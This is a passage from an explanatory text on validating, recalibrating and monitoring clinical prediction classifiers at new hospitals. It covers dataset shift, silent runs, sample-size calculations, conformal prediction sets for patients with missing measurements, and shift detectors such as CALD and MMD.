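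These measurements don't rank the shifts by the damage they cause, because real hospitals differ in several ways at once and comparisons between them can easily mislead. For example, a least-squares model trained at Long Beach had an error of 0.58 in Budapest but 1.83 at Cleveland. Class balance changes more in the move to Budapest, so it can't explain why the error was higher at Cleveland. Missing measurements seem to explain it, since Long Beach and Budapest both lack nearly all vessel counts and most thallium scans, while Cleveland has them.

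But the Budapest model also learned almost nothing about vessel counts, and its error at Cleveland was only 0.64, which contradicts that explanation. The Long Beach source differs from Budapest in its share of sick patients, its cholesterol zeros and its lack of women, and any of these could have combined with the missing measurements to produce the larger error.

A developer can separate the effects of these changes by simulating them on held-back source patients. They can resample the classes to match the target hospital's balance, delete the measurements the target lacks, and weight the patients to match the target's age distribution, first one change at a time and then together. Testing each candidate model family this way shows which loses the least performance under the changes expected at that target. The test can't include concept shift.

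## Testing and monitoring the classifier at the new hospital

The final test of a classifier uses the target hospital's own patients and their outcomes. A sensible order of work is:

1. Run the classifier silently on local patients.
2. Collect their outcomes.
3. Compare predictions with outcomes, for all patients and then separately for those with and without each important measurement.
4. Choose the smallest update that removes the errors: none, a new intercept, recalibration or retraining.
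5. Put the classifier into use and keep monitoring it.

### The silent run

In a silent run, the classifier makes predictions for current patients but staff don't see them. This protects patients from untested advice and stops the predictions from influencing the outcomes they are compared with. If doctors saw a predicted 40% risk of death and responded with treatment that halved it, only 20% of such patients would die, and a correct classifier would look badly calibrated.

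A silent run also takes its data from the same feed as real use. A historical file contains laboratory results that arrived hours after admission, but a live classifier has to predict before they arrive. More measurements can therefore be missing in live use than in the hospital's past records.

### How many outcomes the hospital needs

Sensitivity depends only on sick patients, so their number determines how precisely a hospital can estimate it. For a 95% interval that extends a given margin on either side,

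sick patients needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 - sensitivity) / margin²

Estimating a sensitivity of 80% with a margin of 5 points requires 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246, sick patients. The total number of patients needed depends on how common the disease is. The table shows this total for Budapest's share of sick patients and for a rarer disease, along with the number needed to estimate a specificity of 80% with the same margin.

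| | 36% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients needed for sensitivity | about 680 | about 4,920 |
| Patients needed for specificity | about 385 | about 260 |

A hospital with 500 suitable admissions a month would need less than six weeks in the first case and about ten months in the second. If patients who lack a certain measurement make up a fifth of the sick, the hospital needs five times as many patients to get the same precision for them.

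The hospital can detect errors in the average prediction much sooner than it can tell how many cases the classifier misses. With 1,000 patients and a 5% prevalence, it knows the true share of sick patients to within about 1.4 percentage points, but the sensitivity only to within about 11. It can therefore find out within a few months whether the classifier predicts twice the actual risk.

### Choosing an update

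| What the local outcomes show | Update | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No error larger than chance would produce, in a sample big enough to reveal one | None | 0 |
| Wrong average, slope near 1 | New intercept | 1 |
| Wrong slope | Recalibration with an intercept and a slope | 2 |
| Errors that differ between missingness groups | A separate intercept for each group | 1 per group |
| AUC well below that of a model fitted to local patients | Retraining | Many |

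An update that adjusts more parameters always fits the patients used to make it at least as well as a simpler update does. The analyst should therefore compare the updates on other local patients and keep the simplest one that does about as well as the best.

A new intercept or an ordinary recalibration leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, so neither can raise the AUC. Separate intercepts for different groups of patients can raise it, because they change how patients in one group rank against those in another. At hospital B in the earlier lactate example, where the sickest patients had no recorded lactate, the average prediction was nearly right overall but far off both for patients with a recorded lactate and for those without.

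| Hospital B | Lactate recorded | Lactate missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the source's mask | 31% | 3% |
| Actual risk | 5% | 13% |
| Factor that corrects the odds | 0.125 | 5.3 |

Applying these two factors to the classifier that also uses heart rate raises its AUC from 0.58 to 0.78 without retraining. The hospital needs enough deaths in both groups to estimate the factors, but at hospital B only 20 of every 1,000 patients have a lactate measurement recorded and later die.

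### When only tested patients have outcomes

Some outcomes, such as a raised level of a heart enzyme, are known only for patients whom doctors chose to test. These patients are usually not typical, so the classifier's error among them can be a poor estimate of its error among all patients. Developers who use outcomes from the source hospital to predict the error at a target hospital face both this problem and a changed patient mix.

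Suppose the classifier is wrong for 10% of patients under 65 and 25% of older ones, as in the earlier age example, but this time at both hospitals. Older patients make up 20% of patients at the source hospital and 50% at the target. The source hospital tests half of its younger patients and a tenth of its older ones.

| Estimate of the error at the target | |
|---|---|
| Tested source patients, uncorrected | 10.7% |
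| Corrected only for the age mix | 12.5% |
| Corrected only for who had the test | 13.0% |
| Corrected for both | 17.5% |

The actual error is 17.5%. The full correction weights each tested patient by

(share of such patients at target / share at source) / probability of being tested

which is 1.25 for a younger patient and 25 for an older one. With 1,000 source patients, only 20 older ones have a test result, and the effective sample size is about 76 instead of 420.

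*Beyond the Training Distribution* proposes a less noisy way to combine the two corrections. The method fits a model that predicts the classifier's error from a patient's features, averages the predictions over the target's patients, and then corrects the average using the weighted errors of tested source patients. The remaining bias depends on the product of the mistakes in the error model and in the weights, so it is small if either is accurate.

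The study evaluated the method on real patient features from eICU, with simulated outcomes and testing so that the true error was known. About 30% of source patients had an outcome, and testing became steadily rarer with age, even though older patients had the highest risk. The combined method had the least bias at all three shifted hospitals, but its typical error, which includes random noise, was not always the smallest. A correction for patient mix alone did about as well at one hospital, as did a correction for testing alone at another.

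The study then used four real outcomes from the first 12 to 24 hours of intensive care: low blood oxygen and raised levels of BNP (a sign of strain on the heart), troponin and creatine kinase. For BNP at two of the target hospitals and low oxygen at one, the uncorrected estimate and the estimate corrected only for testing were both significantly lower than the combined one. A developer relying on either of the lower estimates would have expected the classifier to perform better than the combined estimate indicated. Nobody knows the outcomes of the untested patients, so these results can't show which estimate was right.

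All the corrections assume that the recorded features explain who gets tested. This assumption can fail when doctors order tests because a patient looks ill. In simulations where an unrecorded variable affected both testing and the outcome, every method became biased. A target hospital running its own validation can avoid the assumption by testing a random sample of the patients whom doctors would not have tested, or by choosing an outcome that it records for everyone, such as death in hospital.

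### Prediction sets and missing measurements

The sets of possible outcomes mentioned earlier come from conformal prediction, which promises that a set will contain the true outcome at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For death in hospital, the set can contain death, survival, both or neither. The method works with any classifier:

1. For each local patient with a known outcome, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to that outcome.
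2. Sort the scores and take the one at position 0.9 × (number of patients + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. With 99 patients this is the 90th smallest.
3. For a new patient, include every outcome whose score would be at or below the threshold.

With a threshold of 0.35, a patient with a 10% predicted risk of death gets the set "survival", because survival's score of 0.10 is below the threshold and death's score of 0.90 is above it. A patient with a 50% risk gets an empty set, which always counts as a miss, because both outcomes score 0.50. With a threshold of 0.60, the second patient's set would include both outcomes.

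The coverage guarantee holds if new patients come from the same population as the patients used to set the threshold, but only as an average over all patients. Suppose the prediction sets contain the true outcome for 92.5% of patients with a recorded lactate and 80% of patients without one. If 80% of patients have a recorded lactate, the average is 90%. At a hospital where only half do, the average would fall to about 86%, even if the rate within each group stayed the same.

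Setting a separate threshold for each group restores the 90% in both, so a change in the missing rate then does no harm. Separate thresholds can't prevent a failure if the classifier's errors within a group change, for example because doctors at the target hospital skip the test for different reasons.

You and colleagues tested separate thresholds in September 2026 on 106,488 eICU records from 82 hospitals and on 58,879 patients from six intensive care units of the MIMIC-IV hospital. Using data not used to set the thresholds, they chose the measurement whose missing rate varied most between sites, and they split patients by whether staff had recorded it. For each method they calculated the worst-group gap, the larger of the two groups' distances from 90%. Across three types of classifier and the two databases, separate thresholds reduced this gap by a median of 1.9 points. For logistic regression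 in eICU, the gap fell from 4.0 to 2.1 points.

Those results pool patients from all test hospitals. When You and colleagues calculated the gap at each eICU hospital and then averaged the gaps, most of the benefit disappeared.

| Reduction in the worst-group gap, in points | Hospitals pooled | Within hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.91 | 0.45 |
| XGBoost | 0.34 | -0.23 |
| Neural network | 1.17 | 0.04 |

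The negative value means that separate thresholds made the gap slightly larger for XGBoost. Both XGBoost figures are small enough to be chance.

Dividing patients into three groups by predicted risk gave smaller gaps than dividing them by the chosen measurement in five of six comparisons, and in all six when You et al. also checked dozens of other measurements. But dividing by risk does not guarantee anything for patients who lack a particular measurement, and it often produced larger, less informative sets.

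An overall rate near 90% can also hide a much lower rate among patients who die. With XGBoost in eICU, the sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of all patients but for only 16.1% of those who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so the sets could miss most deaths and still come close to the target. Setting thresholds by predicted risk and outcome together raised the figure for deaths to 90.8%, but the sets for 63.7% of patients then contained both outcomes, which is no help to a doctor.

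### How opposite errors cancel

You et al. construct an example of two hospitals of equal size in which pooling hides every error. Staff at each hospital record the measurement for half of the patients.

| Sets that contain the true outcome | Measurement recorded | Measurement missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 80% | 100% |
| Hospital 2 | 100% | 80% |
| Both hospitals pooled | 90% | 90% |

The pooled figures match the target exactly, but each hospital has a group whose sets fail twice as often as intended. The pooled figures also depend on each hospital's share of the patients. If hospital 1 supplied 80% of them, the figures would be 84% and 96%.

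Such cancellation explains most of the lost benefit for logistic regression and the neural network in eICU. XGBoost's result changed sign because of how pooling weights the hospitals. A pooled figure for patients without a measurement comes mainly from hospitals where many patients lack it, and giving each hospital the same weight in both groups was enough to reverse the result.

A target hospital should therefore check its own patient groups instead of relying on a pooled result from elsewhere. This requires a large sample. With 100 patients in a group, the 95% interval around a rate of 90% extends about 6 points on either side, which is several times the improvement from separate thresholds. In an example from You and colleagues, comparing the pooled gaps failed to identify the better method 64% of the time with 25 patients from each group at each hospital, and 2% of the time with 1,000.

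### Monitoring without outcomes

A classifier that passes its local test can still perform worse later. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* lists changes in patients, clinical practice, equipment and diseases among the causes. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* argues that health systems therefore need ongoing monitoring and maintenance. Outcomes arrive late, so a hospital also needs warnings that don't depend on them.

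The monitoring that takes the least effort is to track each feature's missing rate and average, the average prediction, and the share of patients above the threshold. A sudden change in one feature often points to its cause, such as a laboratory switching to a new unit of measurement. But frequent checks produce false alarms. When nothing has changed, testing 14 features every week at the 5% significance level gives an average of 0.7 false alarms a week, compared with about 0.7 a year at the 0.1% level.

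Automatic detectors are meant to check all features together and react only to changes that harm the classifier. One example is Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement (CALD), a monitor that Nguyen and colleagues designed for tabular foundation models.

1. Set aside some source patients with known outcomes, called the anchor.
2. Take a batch of other source patients and note the model's predictions for them.
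3. Briefly retrain the last part of the model to stay right about the anchor while contradicting its own predictions for the batch. Record its error on the anchor afterwards.
4. Restore the model and repeat with many source batches, to learn which anchor errors are normal.
5. Do the same with a batch of target patients, and raise an alarm if the anchor error is lower than 95% of the normal ones.

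A low error is the warning sign because the retraining aims to make the model reverse its predictions on the batch while still doing well on the anchor. The model can do both if the batch is very different from the anchor, but if they are similar, reversing its predictions on the batch also spoils its predictions on the anchor.

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 shifts with batches of 128, using two foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 points. The table shows the share of batches that set off an alarm in five of the 14 shifts, for both CALD and a simpler detector based on MMD.

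| | Heart disease | Diabetes readmission | Bank marketing | Credit default | Census income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy, in points | -15.6 | +2.3 | -4.4 | -2.8 | +9.4 |
| CALD with TabPFN | 71% | 92% | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| CALD with TabICL | 71% | 100% | 100% | 24% | 0% |
| MMD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the heart disease shift was harmful by this definition. CALD missed 29% of the heart disease batches, although it caught nearly every batch in the other six harmful shifts when paired with the better of the two models. Several simpler detectors caught every heart disease batch, but they also reacted to most of the harmless shifts. CALD was more selective, but it still raised false alarms for more than half of the batches in four of the seven harmless shifts with TabPFN and in three with TabICL. The diabetes result is the most worrying for a hospital, because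 the alarm went off almost every time even though accuracy improved.

The 71% may also be optimistic, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the retraining speed for each dataset using batches they knew to be shifted, and a hospital wouldn't have such batches. At one fixed speed, the anchor errors for heart disease with TabPFN hardly differed between normal and shifted batches.

CALD does not cover pure prior shift or concept shift. A hospital can look for prior shift by estimating its class balance from the predictions, though this method has the weaknesses already described. To find concept shift, it has to keep collecting outcomes, for instance by reviewing a random sample of charts every month. CALD also does not cover engineering errors such as swapped columns, which is another reason to keep the simple checks.

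### Monitoring at seven Toronto hospitals

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested monitoring and updating a classifier on the records of 143,049 patients in general medicine wards at seven Toronto-area hospitals. The classifier, a neural network for data that arrive over time, predicted every 24 hours whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. It used 91 features, including laboratory tests, transfusions and imaging reports. The shift detector used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare the classifier's outputs for source and target patients, so it doesn't detect changes in the features that leave the predictions unaffected.

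The detector detected a shift when the target patients were younger than 65 or came from nursing homes or other acute care institutions. It also did so when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer, which is close to a missingness shift within a single hospital. After these changes, AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases. After the BNP change, it fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. A hospital that tracked how often measurements were missing would probably have noticed both changes without the detector.

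The detector found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, or over the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole. A rolling 14-day window did detect a shift in April 2020, during the first wave, so a comparison over a long period can miss a short disturbance.

Models transferred well from academic to community hospitals but not in the other direction, where AUC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. Training on all seven hospitals raised AUC by an average of 0.04 at both types of hospital, while training only on community hospitals raised it by 0.05 at the community hospitals. Starting with a model for the same type of hospital and adjusting its last layer to local patients helped at six of the seven hospitals.

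Subasri and colleagues then simulated 18 months of use, from March 2019 to August 2020. Updating the model when the detector raised an alarm worked better than updating on a fixed schedule. The best version tested 1,000 hospital stays at the 1% significance level and retrained on the previous 60 days of data. Longer retraining made the model overfit the recent patients and lose what it had learned earlier. These settings suit one task in one region, so another hospital would have to find its own.

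Updating the model reportedly raised its AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with never updating it, which is hard to believe. AUC cannot exceed 1, so the model that was never updated could have scored no more than 0.56, barely better than chance. The figure may be a misprint. Updating plausibly helped, but the study gives no reliable estimate of how much.

Updating becomes riskier once staff act on the predictions. The simulation could not include staff responses. If warnings lead to treatment that saves patients, the patients who were flagged as high risk will usually survive in the new data. A classifier retrained on these data would predict a lower risk for similar patients, and doctors might then stop treating them. If the hospital records who received treatment after a warning, the analyst can look for this effect before accepting an update.
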